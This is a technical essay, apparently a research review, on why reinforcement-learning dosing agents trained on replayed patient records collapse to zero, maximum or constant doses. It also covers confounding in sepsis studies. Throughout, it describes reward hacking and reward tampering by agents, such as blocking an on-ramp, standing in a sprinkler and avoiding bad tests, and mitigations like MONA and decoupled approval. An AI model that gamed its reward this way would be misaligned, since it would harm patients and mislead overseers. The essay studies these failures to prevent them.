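Some designers might write their medical knowledge directly into the reward, for example by adding a point per unit of insulin when the current reading is above 180 and subtracting a point per unit when it is below 70. On a replayed record, the policy that maximizes this reward gives the maximum dose above 180 and nothing below 70. Between those readings, the dose doesn't affect the reward, so the policy can give any amount. In the toy record, the reading is above 180 at all four steps, so the agent gives the maximum dose of 5 units each time.

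That may be a reasonable treatment for this patient, but the agent hasn't discovered it. The reward would produce the same policy if the syringe contained water or insulin ten times as strong. If the rule uses the next reading instead of the current one, the agent has to learn to forecast glucose, so it learns how glucose tends to change under the clinician's treatment, but still nothing about the effect of its own doses.

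A more refined rule has the same problem. Suppose the reward is

r = −(a − (current reading − 120)/S)²

where S is the designer's estimate of how far one unit lowers glucose. With S = 50, the best doses are 1.6, 2, 2.4 and 1.6 units. With S = 25 they are twice as large. Both policies earn a perfect score of zero under their own formula, and nothing in the replay indicates which value of S is right for the patient. A designer who already knows S could write the rule as an ordinary program. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* does this with announced meals: a standard calculator sets the mealtime dose, and the learned policy controls the remaining insulin, between 0 and 10 units per hour.

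### Penalties for changing the dose

Large jumps in a dose can be undesirable, so a designer may reduce the reward by k times the squared difference between the current dose and the previous one. The best policy is then to keep the dose constant. If the agent can choose its starting dose freely, constant doses of 0, 3 and 5 units all score the same.

Adding a penalty for the drug breaks this tie in favour of zero, but the agent may take several steps to get there. Suppose it takes over from a clinician who was giving 3 units per step, k is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.02 per unit of insulin. Over four steps, the best doses are 2.6, 2.3, 2.1 and 2.0 units. Over eight steps, they shrink at every step and reach zero only at the last one. On a chart this could look like a clinician weaning a patient off the drug, although the doses don't depend on the patient's readings.

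Here the previous dose affects the reward for the next one, so the problem no longer splits into separate steps. The agent has to plan ahead, but only to find how to reduce its own doses with the least loss of reward.

### Other choices left to the agent

If the agent can do anything besides choose a dose, it may be able to raise its score that way. In the toy record every reward is negative, and an agent that gives no insulin scores −3.40 over the four steps. If it can end the episode after the first step, it can score −1.00 instead. Adding 2 points to every step has no medical meaning, but it makes staying the better choice, because all four steps now earn 4.60 and leaving after the first earns 1.00.

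Some simulations end the episode when a reading becomes extreme. In *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, synthetic patients leave the simulation early if their oxygen level falls very low. An agent that could affect the oxygen level might learn to cause or prevent this ending, but on a replayed record the recorded level determines when the episode ends, so the agent can't use the rule to raise its score.

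An agent that can prolong an episode may collect small rewards for longer. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) describes an agent that searched for dangerous situations in a simulated robot workplace. It kept creating moderately risky situations to accumulate reward. Extra rules for ending the episode reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. Scoring only the riskiest moment of each episode eliminated it in the test runs.

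An agent that controls measurement has another way to raise its score. Riachi and colleagues warn that an agent that also chooses medical tests might avoid those likely to give bad results. If the toy reward counted only the readings the agent asked for, an agent that never measured glucose and gave no insulin would score 0 instead of −3.40. The timing of a decision can matter too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) lists premature action and unnecessary questioning among the failures that its synthetic cases exposed. Designers of such systems have to set a penalty for each question, and a poorly chosen penalty can push an agent towards either error.

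### Why more penalties do not supply the missing information

The table shows the best doses under several of these formulas. The last column gives the scores of the same doses under the toy example's original reward, assuming each unit lowers every later reading by 10 mg/dL. The clinician's score is −3.64.

| Reward used on the replayed record | Best doses (units) | Total insulin | Original score if insulin works |
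|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose score minus any drug cost | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −6.40 |
| Dose times improvement | 0, 0, 5, 5 | 10 | −5.10 |
| Change penalty plus cost, starting from 3 units | 2.6, 2.3, 2.1, 2.0 | 9 | −4.23 |
| Agreement with the clinician plus cost | 1.6, 3.2, 3.2, 1.6 | 9.6 | −4.19 |
| Insulin rewarded above 180 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | −2.60 |

The last policy does better than the clinician, but only because this patient needed more insulin and the formula happened to favour large doses. The recording is equally consistent with insulin that is three times as strong. In that case, the readings without insulin would have been 280, 420, 500 and 520, and the clinician's doses would still have produced the recorded values. Giving 5 units at each of the first three steps would bring glucose to 130, 120 and then 50, which is dangerously low. Training on the replayed record would lead to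 the same doses in both cases.

A new penalty changes how the formula ranks doses, but it adds no evidence about what the doses do. A designer can always find a reward that makes a particular dosing rule optimal on the record, such as one that penalises any departure from the rule. Choosing the right rule still requires knowing how the patient responds. Logged doses from many patients who received different treatments contain some of this information, but a replay environment discards it when it pairs the recorded outcomes with the agent's doses.

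A fixed sequence of observations does not always cause this problem. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning for Malaria Control* (2021) describes a task in which the agent chooses interventions for years 1 to 5, and the years follow one another whatever it does. But the reward for each year depends on the intervention, so the agent can learn which ones work.

Recorded observations can also be enough when the agent's choices only determine what it sees. *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026) trained a medical agent that requests views and measurements from a patient's stored scans and decides when to stop. The training software looks up the stored result for the exact request, so a different request can return a different result. The stored result is correct because looking at a scan does not change the patient's body. A comparable store for insulin would need the glucose reading that follows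 every possible dose, but a hospital record contains only the reading that followed the dose the clinician chose.

### The search for published cases

Searches of arXiv and PubMed, and one general web search, found no study that trained a standard algorithm on fully replayed patient records and reported a collapse to low, maximum or constant doses. The searches did not cover code repositories, forums or news, where people may be more likely to describe a failed training run than in a journal. Some of these failures could also be mistaken for success, because a policy that always gives 20% less insulin than the clinician is much harder to recognise as broken than one that gives none. For now, only the derivation supports the claim that these policies appear on replayed records, and there is no published evidence of how often researchers make the mistake.

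The study by Taku and colleagues uses the most similar method and data. They trained a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network, in an environment built from the records of twelve people with diabetes. The environment had adjustable insulin sensitivity and decay, which suggests that glucose responded to the doses. Their result of 64.06% of time in the target range is therefore not evidence about full replay.

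Eghbali and colleagues trained an agent on data from intensive-care patients. It gave much less propofol than the clinicians did (an average of 10.49 units against 24.23) but slightly more of the opioid painkiller fentanyl (15.9 against 15.1). The environment was not a replay, because a neural network computed the patient's next state. On a fully replayed record, a penalty on the amount of medication would push the doses of both drugs towards zero.

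Cai and colleagues trained on logged doses from 1,293 operations. Their method recommended an average of 3.719 milligrams of propofol per kilogram per hour, about 5% below the anaesthetists' 3.921. On the same data, soft actor-critic, an algorithm designed for live interaction, chose doses that differed from the anaesthetists' by 79% on average, compared with 8% for their method. They attribute this failure to errors in the estimated value of doses that were rare or absent in the log. The log still paired each dose with the outcome that followed it.

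The same penalty can work well when patients respond to the drug, as it did in an anaesthesia experiment with simulated patients. HospiMedica's *Advanced AI Systems Could Assist Anesthesiologists in Operating Room* reports that the researchers compared several reward systems, including one with no penalties, and that the most effective one penalised every dose. The simulation modelled how propofol reaches the brain and alters consciousness, so an agent that gave too little would lose reward because the patient was not unconscious enough. If the patient's brain activity were replayed from a recording, giving too little would not reduce the reward, and according to the derivation the same penalty would lead to zero dosing.

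## How this differs from reward hacking in a responsive environment

A dosing agent can learn to undertreat a simulated patient whose glucose responds to insulin if the reward penalizes insulin too heavily. Reducing the penalty corrects that agent, because it then gains more from better glucose than it loses on insulin. An agent trained on a replayed record also gives too little insulin, but reducing the penalty makes no difference as long as it stays above zero. The recorded glucose doesn't change with the dose, so the dose affects the reward only through the penalty.

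### Routes from an action to the reward

The simplest route is direct: a smaller dose incurs a smaller penalty, whatever happens to the patient.

An action can also raise the reward by changing the world. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to drive a few of the cars on a simulated highway and rewarded them for the average speed of all the cars. The larger neural networks learned to stop their cars on the on-ramp. Cars on the main road, which greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rose. With the stopped cars stuck on the ramp, the average journey took longer.

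An action can also change a measurement without changing the thing measured. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a small grid world in which a robot should water tomatoes. If the robot stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes appear watered, and it gets a reward for that. Riachi and colleagues warn about an agent that does the same by avoiding medical tests likely to give bad results. In *reward tampering*, the agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or with the computer memory that stores the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

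An agent trained on a replayed record can hack its reward only by the direct route. Its doses can't change the patient or disturb the glucose sensor, because the readings were recorded before training began. An agent that also chooses when to measure or when to stop can influence which readings count towards its reward, but it can't alter them. Tampering would require access to the files or the training software, which a program that outputs one dose per step doesn't have.

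### Planning and exploration

A hack in a responsive environment may take many steps to take effect. Laidlaw and colleagues show this for a glucose-control policy whose doses were close to a sensible base policy's but slightly smaller on average. The small shortfalls added up, and the patient's typical glucose ended far outside the healthy range. Comparing the two policies one dose at a time would have shown little difference.

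On a replayed record, an agent's actions don't change what it observes next, so a poor action at one step doesn't reduce the reward available at later steps. An agent that can't plan at all therefore has the same best policy as one that plans perfectly.

Exploration matters less for the same reason. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards across four environments and trained agents of different capability, mostly by varying network size. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the true objective. In four of those five, the decline came suddenly at some threshold, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour, such as blocking the on-ramp instead of merging its cars normally as the smaller networks did.

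A replayed record has no hidden strategy for a stronger agent to find. The agent receives the penalty for a dose at the same step it gives the dose, and the best policy is to give a dose of zero at every step, which even the smallest network can represent. The derivation therefore gives no reason to expect a capability threshold, although noise in the recorded readings can slow down any agent. Testing a small network first would have looked reassuring on the highway, but it would not make training on a record any safer.

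### What the training curve can reveal

In a simulator, researchers can plot the true objective next to the reward they are training on. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern, found in several studies, in which both scores rise at first, then the true one collapses while the training reward keeps rising. A researcher who measures the true objective can stop training when it collapses.

On a replayed record, a separate health score can't collapse, because it is the same for every policy, apart from differences in which patients are sampled. The total reward can rise by at most the drug penalty the agent started with. In the toy example, an agent that begins with the clinician's doses can improve only from −3.64 to −3.40. On a chart, this looks like a modest but successful training run with no harm to the patient.

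Correlation between the written reward and the true objective is also poor evidence of safety. Pan and colleagues found that the two were positively correlated in most of their settings, including ones where reward hacking occurred. Building on this, Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations a base policy encounters, and call the proxy hackable if optimizing it produces a policy that does worse than the base policy on the true reward.

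A replayed record can make this correlation almost perfect. Over the four steps of the toy example, the correlation between the full reward and its glucose part is 0.998 under the clinician's doses. This is because the recorded readings account for nearly all the variation in both, and the correlation would be just as high if insulin had no effect.

### When the loop closes

An agent trained in a responsive simulator makes its mistakes on simulated patients. If it learns to withhold insulin, their glucose rises and the agent observes the high readings. An agent trained on a replayed record has no effect on glucose during training. Unless its developers test it in a simulator first, its doses will first affect glucose when a real patient receives them.

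The readings may then leave the range the agent has trained on. The highest reading in the toy record is 240 mg/dL, because the clinician was giving insulin. Without insulin, the patient would reach 240 and then 300. An agent that has learned to give no insulin at any reading will still give none at 300. A neural network that has only approximately learned this on readings up to 240 might output some other dose at 300, but nothing in its training would make that dose sensible.

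### The same glucose task with a responsive patient

The closest published comparison uses the glucose simulator that Fox and colleagues built on. In the original version by Pan and colleagues, the faulty reward led to more insulin rather than less. They trained agents to minimize health risk, but the true objective was to minimize the expected cost of treatment for a patient with little money. They priced an emergency visit for dangerously low glucose at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger networks reduced the risk further than smaller ones, but they gave more insulin and their treatment cost more overall.

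Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles, making patient health the true objective and training the agent on a proxy that prioritized reducing the cost of insulin. The table shows the median health score from five training runs, in thousands, where higher is better.

| Policy | Health score (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Trained on the health score itself | −43.4 |
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the cost proxy | −599.0 |

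The agent trained on cost scored about eight times as badly as the base policy. The simulated patient responded to every dose, so the agent could have learned that insulin improves health, but the proxy gave it too little reward for improving the patient's health.

Neither study varied the price of insulin to find where undertreatment begins. The toy example's zero-dosing threshold of 0.40 per unit depends on the size of the penalty for high glucose. If a reward counted only the two costs that Pan and colleagues list, insulin and emergency visits for low glucose, the best policy would give no insulin even in a responsive simulator, however cheap the drug was, because insulin would add to both costs.

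Better rewards help in the simulator but not on a replayed record. If a designer adds a large enough penalty for high glucose in the simulator, the agent will learn to give insulin. Changing the reward to health alone also works there, as the score of −43.4 shows. On a replayed record, neither change would give the agent a reason to treat.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage by keeping the same proxy but penalizing the agent for departing from the base policy. Penalizing differences in the doses did not help; the two versions scored −73.4 and −74.8, slightly below the base policy. Penalizing differences in the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, worked much better. The best version scored −47.6, because it discouraged the agent from letting glucose drift into ranges that the base policy rarely reached.

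That advantage would disappear on a replayed record. Every policy encounters the same readings with the same frequencies d(s), so the occupancy measure of a policy π is

μ(s, a) = d(s) · π(a | s)

When actions do not change the observed states, two policies can differ only in their doses. A penalty on the states they reach is zero for both, and a penalty on states and actions together becomes a penalty on doses. Laidlaw and colleagues prove the same equivalence for contextual bandits. The penalty on doses could still keep an agent close to the base policy's doses, but only by making it copy them, as formulas that reward agreement with a clinician do.

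### Repairing the reward from preferences

Another approach is to correct the proxy itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, developed a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) and tested it on the same glucose task with the cost proxy. The repaired reward is

r = r_proxy + g

where g is a correction that a neural network learns. Each round has four steps. The method trains a policy on the current reward, runs it alongside a reference policy, collects preferences between the two sets of results, and refits g to all the preferences so far. On pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly, the fitting procedure keeps g small. On the others, it favours lowering the reward of the worse result over raising that of the better one, since a typical hack earns reward that it shouldn't.

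A glucose episode lasted 5,760 steps, which is 20 days at five minutes each. In each round, 39 runs of each policy gave 1,521 pairs, although the team had to cut the long episodes into thirds to fit them into memory. No people took part. A computer generated each preference from the health scores of the two results, A and B, with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G_A − G_B)))

where G is the health return. The better result usually wins, and the choice becomes less predictable as the returns get closer.

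On the glucose task, PBRR outperformed every method the team compared it with, including methods that learned a reward from scratch, and its policies did better than the reference policy. The reference policy didn't have to be good, since PBRR worked even with a randomly initialized one. But when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new glucose policies on the repaired reward for much longer than they had during the repair, performance got worse. The simulated preferences also came directly from the true objective, which real clinicians could report only imperfectly.

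PBRR depends on the two policies producing different results for the patient. If both ran on the same replayed record, they would produce identical glucose readings and health returns. The difference G_A − G_B would be zero, so the formula would give a probability of one half for every pair, and the preferences used for learning would be random. If the policies ran on different patients' records, the preferences would reflect which patients were healthier, regardless of the doses.

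A clinician comparing the same two runs could do better than the formula. The clinician might well prefer the run with 4 units of insulin after a reading of 240 to the run with none, but would do so because of what they know about insulin, not because of anything that happened on the record.

### Reward hacking or model exploitation?

Zero dosing on a replayed record is reward hacking in the broad sense used so far. Formal definitions are narrower, and only some of them cover this case.

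Skalse and colleagues hold the environment fixed and compare two reward functions. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one of them and J₂(π) for its return under the other. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that moving from one policy to the other looks like an improvement under one reward and a loss under the other. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. A reward that pays only for the attic and the bedroom is safe in this sense. A reward that pays only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then beats cleaning the other two rooms.

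The definition is strict. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) instead holds the reward fixed and compares two *transition models*, which are descriptions of how actions change the state. A pair of models is *exploitable* if one policy has a higher return than another under one model but a lower return under the other. For insulin, the two models would be a real patient and the replayed record.

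The toy example can show how the two definitions differ. Suppose the designer does want a penalty of 0.02 per unit of insulin, so the written reward is right. The table compares giving the clinician's doses with giving no insulin, under that penalty and under a mistaken penalty of 0.50.

| Price per unit | Dynamics | Clinician's doses | No insulin | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (intended) | Insulin works | −3.64 | −6.40 | Clinician |
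| 0.02 (intended) | Replayed record | −3.64 | −3.40 | No insulin |
| 0.50 (mistaken) | Insulin works | −9.40 | −6.40 | No insulin |
| 0.50 (mistaken) | Replayed record | −9.40 | −3.40 | No insulin |

When the replayed record is used with the intended reward, only the dynamics are wrong. This is model exploitation, because policies rank in the opposite order on the record from how they would rank with a patient who responds to insulin. It is not reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it, because the written and intended rewards are the same function.

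If the price is mistaken but the patient responds to doses, the dynamics are right and the reward is wrong, so this is reward hacking rather than model exploitation. If the price is mistaken and the patient is a recording that doesn't respond to doses, giving no drug still scores higher than the clinician's doses when only one of the two errors is corrected.

Under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, no written reward can be hackable in the replay environment if the designer cares only about glucose. Every policy run on the record has the same true return, so the true reward never ranks one policy below another. This holds however much harm a policy trained on the written reward would do to a patient. Because the definition holds the environment fixed, it is informative only if that environment is the real one.

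The definition of exploitation misses a similar case. If the reward depends only on the readings, the record gives every policy the same return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls such a model *trivial*, and a trivial model can't be exploitable because it never ranks one policy above another. Once the reward includes a small penalty for insulin, the record is no longer trivial and can be exploitable.

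The paper's main theorem is that exploitation is nearly unavoidable. If the policies under consideration include every small variation on at least one policy that gives each action some probability, then any two models are exploitable unless one is trivial or both rank all the policies identically. This remains true even if the agent considers only policies close to the best one. Reward hacking is easier to avoid when the list of policies is finite, because for almost any such list some useful but imperfect reward is unhackable, while models have no such guarantee.

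The paper also gives a bound on how serious the disagreement can be. Let δ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any state and action, from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions that never overlap. Let ε be the size of disagreement that the designer can tolerate, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. No disagreement exceeds ε if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

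H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

At a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. A model with a δ of 0.001 permits disagreements of up to about 9 points when the highest possible return is 100. In the toy example, the record and the responsive patient predict different readings with certainty whenever the agent's dose differs from the clinician's, so δ is 1 and the formula reduces to H = 1 + ε. With a horizon of 100, the tolerance ε would have to be 99 points out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing. The theorem assumes a finite number of fully observed states, so these figures are only an illustration for real glucose data.

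The two failures are formally related. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation becomes a case of reward hacking in the real environment under some second reward. This is plausible because training on the record with a sensible reward has the same best policy as training on a real patient with a reward that penalizes insulin and ignores glucose. Reward hacking can't always be turned into model exploitation in the same way. If a reward depends only on the action, changing the dynamics never changes how it ranks two fixed doses, so a bad reward of this kind can be hackable even though no model is exploitable.

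Model exploitation is the more accurate name for zero dosing under a reasonable drug penalty, because correcting the dynamics would fix it and correcting the reward would not. The name can mislead, though, because researchers first used it for policies that steered toward regions where a learned model had little data and made large errors. A replayed record is wrong about the effect of insulin everywhere, so the agent doesn't have to find such a region. Methods that steer an agent away from states where its model is uncertain would not help much, since a model fitted to the replayed transitions could become very certain that insulin does nothing.

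### Cutting the route on purpose

Some safety researchers want to cut the causal routes from an agent's action to its reward. They reason that an agent has an incentive to influence something only if its action can affect that thing and the effect can raise its reward. For example, if no route runs from the action through a sensor to the reward, training gives the agent no reason to interfere with the sensor. Tom Everitt and co-workers have analysed such incentives with causal diagrams.

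An agent trained on a replayed record can't learn to increase its reward by misleading a nurse, disturbing a sensor or keeping a patient in a condition that earns more reward, because none of those strategies would have changed its reward during training. The highway agents could not have learned to block the on-ramp if they had been trained on recorded traffic, because the recorded cars would have driven at the same speed whatever the agents did.

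An agent with no incentive to influence a patient still does so once it controls a real insulin pump, because its doses change the patient's glucose. It can make the patient worse by giving no insulin, even without any incentive to cause harm.

Safety methods that block one way for an agent's actions to influence its feedback usually keep another source of information about those actions. In *decoupled approval*, a method from Jonathan Uesato and co-workers, a supervisor gives feedback on an action drawn separately from the one the agent carries out. If the agent's action corrupts the feedback, the corruption doesn't systematically favour that action. The agent still learns from the supervisor, who has some idea of what the action being judged would lead to.

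*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a different way to mitigate reward hacking that takes several steps. The agent optimizes each action only for its immediate reward, so it gets no credit for an early step that prepares a later hack. An overseer considers future consequences when approving the agent's actions, so the agent doesn't have to plan for them itself. The experiments used grid worlds, a programming task in which the agent develops code against tests, and a simulated loan-application task.

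The approval is essential for dosing because insulin acts over hours, and most of its benefit comes long after the next five-minute reading. An agent that considers only that reading and the price of the drug would tend to undertreat even a patient who responds to insulin. An overseer who knows how insulin works could approve 4 units at a reading of 240 and reject zero, so the agent could learn to treat high glucose without planning ahead.

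The same overseer could also make a replayed record useful. The recording would supply realistic readings, the agent would propose a dose at each one, and a clinician would score the proposal. The agent's doses would still not affect the readings, but the reward would no longer depend only on the price of the doses. The policy could be only as good as the clinician's judgement, and it would not have been trained on the glucose levels that its own doses produce.

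## Undertreatment learned from logged treatment decisions

In offline learning from logged actions, each reading followed the dose the clinician actually gave, so if a drug works, the log contains evidence of its effect. A policy trained on the log can still recommend too little treatment, because estimating the effect requires comparing patients whom clinicians treated differently, usually for a reason.

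Most of the evidence concerns the doses such policies recommend, because few researchers have tested the policies on patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline learning published between 2016 and 2026. Only three tested their models in a prospective human trial and two in a simulator, while the other 45 used only historical data.

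### Sicker patients get more treatment

Clinicians give more treatment to sicker patients, who also die more often. Treatment can therefore correlate with death in the records even if it saves lives, a bias called *confounding by indication*. The table shows an invented log of 2,000 patients.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
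| Mild illness | 100 | 2 (2%) | 900 | 36 (4%) |
| Severe illness | 900 | 270 (30%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 272 (27.2%) | 1,000 | 86 (8.6%) |

If the treated and untreated patients within each row are otherwise alike, treatment halves mortality in mild illness and cuts it from 50% to 30% in severe illness. But in the pooled row, treated patients die three times as often as untreated patients, because 900 of the 1,000 treated patients were severely ill.

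An agent that doesn't observe severity can learn only from the pooled row. With a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, it values treating at 0.728 and withholding at 0.914, so it treats no one and predicts that 8.6% of patients will die. Without treatment, 4% of the mild patients and 50% of the severe ones would actually die, or 540 of the 2,000. Under the clinicians' decisions 358 died, and 320 would have died if everyone had been treated.

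This agent stops treating even without a drug penalty. A designer would have to add a bonus of more than 0.186 per treatment to make it treat anyone. In a replay of the same records, the agent's choice would be unrelated to who died, so both options would show 17.9% mortality and even a tiny drug penalty would make not treating score higher.

Adding severity to the observations fixes the first problem but not the second. On the log, the agent would then learn that treatment helps both groups, and it would stop treating mild patients only if the drug penalty exceeded 0.02, and severe patients only if it exceeded 0.20. On the replay, it would observe 3.8% mortality among mild patients and 32% among severe ones, whether or not it treated them.

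A rough measure of severity may not be enough. Suppose a score puts 90% of patients in the right group, with errors equally common among treated and untreated patients. Among patients labelled severe, 29.7% of the treated and 27.0% of the untreated die. Among those labelled mild, 16.0% of the treated and 4.6% of the untreated die, so treatment still looks harmful in both groups. If the score were right for 95% of patients, the agent would treat those labelled severe but still not those labelled mild.

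*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes the same mechanism in studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians support the blood pressure of sepsis patients with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Some evaluations, including those of a system called the AI Clinician, gave a high estimated value to a policy of using no drugs. In other work, the learned policy associated intensive treatment with death and recommended milder treatments that clinicians had rarely given to such sick patients.

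In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues trained agents with a form of deep Q-learning on the records of 7,956 sepsis patients. They compared the agents' choices with the physicians' at different levels of the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. Physicians commonly gave the sickest patients the highest doses of both fluids and vasopressors, but the agents rarely did. In patients with a SOFA score below 5, the agents were five to seven times as likely as physicians to give vasopressors. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models didn't fully account for severity. That could explain the low doses for the sickest patients, but the simple form of confounding in the table would not explain the extra vasopressors in mild cases.

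Leaving out a patient's treatment history can instead lead an agent to recommend more treatment. In that study, the main version of the agent observed how much treatment a patient had already received, and it recommended vasopressors at about 60% of time points, compared with 16% for physicians. Without that history, the agent recommended them at every time point. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the cumulative harm of treatment, such as fluid in the lungs. A patient who has already received a lot of fluid is likely to do badly and is also less likely to get more. Untreated time points therefore include many patients harmed by earlier treatment, which makes giving more look better than it is.

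Clinicians may also withhold treatment because the goal of care has changed. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes agents that copied the withdrawal of treatment from patients receiving only comfort care. Ji and colleagues tried to exclude such patients by removing those who died within a day of the end of the data and whose vasopressors had been stopped by then.

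### Rewards that lead to less treatment

Many sepsis studies give a reward only at the end of a hospital stay, positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Normed Embeddings for Patient Representation*, compared this kind of reward with two that also score each hour. They first trained a neural network to place every patient state inside a ball, with healthy states near the centre and states close to death near the surface. The squared distance from the centre, d, then served as a measure of risk. Their first hourly reward was

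r₁ = 0.375 · (d(current state) − d(next state))

which is positive if the risk falls. The second used the same difference with ten times the weight and subtracted a penalty when the next state was still risky. None of the rewards contained a cost for the drugs.

The table shows the percentage of patient states in which each policy recommended no treatment, and the percentage in which it recommended any vasopressor. The figures are based on value estimates averaged across several networks.

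| Policy | No treatment | Any vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 27.8 | 16.5 |
| Reward at the end of the stay only | 65.0 | 6.2 |
| First hourly reward added | 26.4 | 43.3 |
| Second hourly reward added | 32.2 | 9.3 |

When Nanayakkara and colleagues instead averaged the networks' recommended actions, the result with the end-of-stay reward was still no treatment in 52.68% of states. They suspect that a single reward per stay provides too little information to learn from, given the limited number of patients and the differences between them.

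Confounding may also contribute. A death at the end of a stay counts against every treatment given during it, and the sickest patients receive the most treatment. An hourly reward compares each patient with their own condition an hour earlier, which removes some of the difference in severity. In the invented log, treatment lowers the risk of death by 2 percentage points for a mild patient and 20 for a severe one. If the reward came from a reliable risk estimate, treated patients would improve by 18.2 points on average and untreated patients would not improve. Even an agent that could not observe severity would then favour treatment, although it would greatly overestimate the benefit for mild patients.

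Nanayakkara and colleagues don't claim that any of the policies is better than the others. The two hourly rewards bring the share of untreated states close to the clinicians' figure, but one of the resulting policies recommends vasopressors far more often than clinicians did and the other less often.

Lu and colleagues found the opposite effect. Their standard reward was the hourly change in a patient's estimated risk of death. They replaced it with a long-term reward based on survival time and, for patients who lived at least a year, on organ failure at the end of the stay. The policies became more aggressive. In one version, the agent chose the highest dose of fluids 40% of the time, compared with about 13% under the standard reward. Both teams used hourly sepsis data from the same public database, so a late reward doesn't reliably make treatment more or less aggressive.

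Some of these differences may also be due to chance. When Lu and colleagues retrained their standard agent, changing only the random starting weights, the share of time points without vasopressors ranged from 27% to 48%. These policies had similar estimated values, which gave little basis for choosing among them.

**Stability and improvement.** An agent rewarded for keeping patients stable can receive more total reward from a long illness than from a quick recovery. Suppose a health score runs from 0 to 1 and the agent's hourly reward is that score. The agent receives 6 points for a patient who stays at 0.6 for ten hours, but only 2.4 for one who goes from 0.6 to 0.8 to 1.0 and then leaves intensive care. If the reward is instead the change in the score, the agent receives nothing for the first patient and 0.4 for the second.

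*medR* uses a reward of the second kind, with a health score that also shrinks over time, so the agent loses reward if recovery is slow. The evidence that simpler rewards favour stability without improvement is indirect. It consists of each reward's correlation, across the clinicians' recorded cases, with a measure of improvement per unit of treatment, and estimates of each policy's return computed from old data. In the dialysis task, the estimated return was −34.73 for the new reward and −34.95 for a plain survival reward, with confidence intervals more than 30 points wide.

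These results also don't show that stability rewards cause undertreatment. Policies trained on the simpler rewards tended to give higher doses than those trained on medR's reward, which includes a penalty for treatment. An agent could keep a patient stable with too much of a drug or too little.

**Pain and survival.** A reward can also favour one drug over another. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) trained two policies on data from 47,144 intensive-care stays to set hourly doses of opioids, propofol and two other kinds of sedative. One policy's reward penalised only reported pain. The other's also penalised death during the stay or within 30 days of discharge, with ten times the weight.

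For patients with more long-term illnesses, the pain-only policy moved towards more opioids and less propofol than the clinicians gave, while the joint policy moved towards fewer opioids and more propofol. Romero-Hernández and Camara then scored how closely the clinicians' doses matched each policy for each stay in the test set. Closer agreement with the pain-only policy was associated with higher mortality (a correlation of 0.119), and closer agreement with the joint policy with lower mortality (−0.316). Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain.

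These correlations may be confounded, because the pain-only policy's doses resemble those that clinicians gave to patients with more illnesses, who were more likely to die anyway. Romero-Hernández and Camara list confounding by indication among the study's limitations and call the findings preliminary.

Researchers also disagree about which deaths a reward should count. *medR* argues for counting only deaths in intensive care when training on outcomes, because an agent that loses reward for a death 60 days after discharge may learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake, and become too conservative. Romero-Hernández and Camara counted later deaths because a drug that relieves pain now may do harm after the patient leaves. A longer follow-up captures more of the treatment's effects, but also more deaths unrelated to it.

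### When treatments and readings are out of step

Hospital staff record measurements and treatments at irregular times, so researchers usually divide a stay into windows of equal length. They pair a summary of the patient's condition in each window with the treatment given in that window. This pairing puts events in the wrong order, according to Emory University, whose computer scientist Shengpu Tang led a 2026 study of the practice in *npj Digital Medicine*. The summary is complete only at the end of the window, after the clinician has chosen the treatment.

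An invented case shows how this can hide the benefit of a drug. A patient's blood pressure is dangerously low at 55 at 8:00. The clinician has given no vasopressor since 4:00 but starts one at 8:30, and by noon the pressure is 75. It is still 75 at 16:00. If each four-hour window keeps its last reading, the faulty pairing produces these transitions:

| Pairing | Pressure the agent observes | Treatment | Next pressure |
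|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, first window | 55 | None | 75 |
| Faulty, second window | 75 | Vasopressor | 75 |
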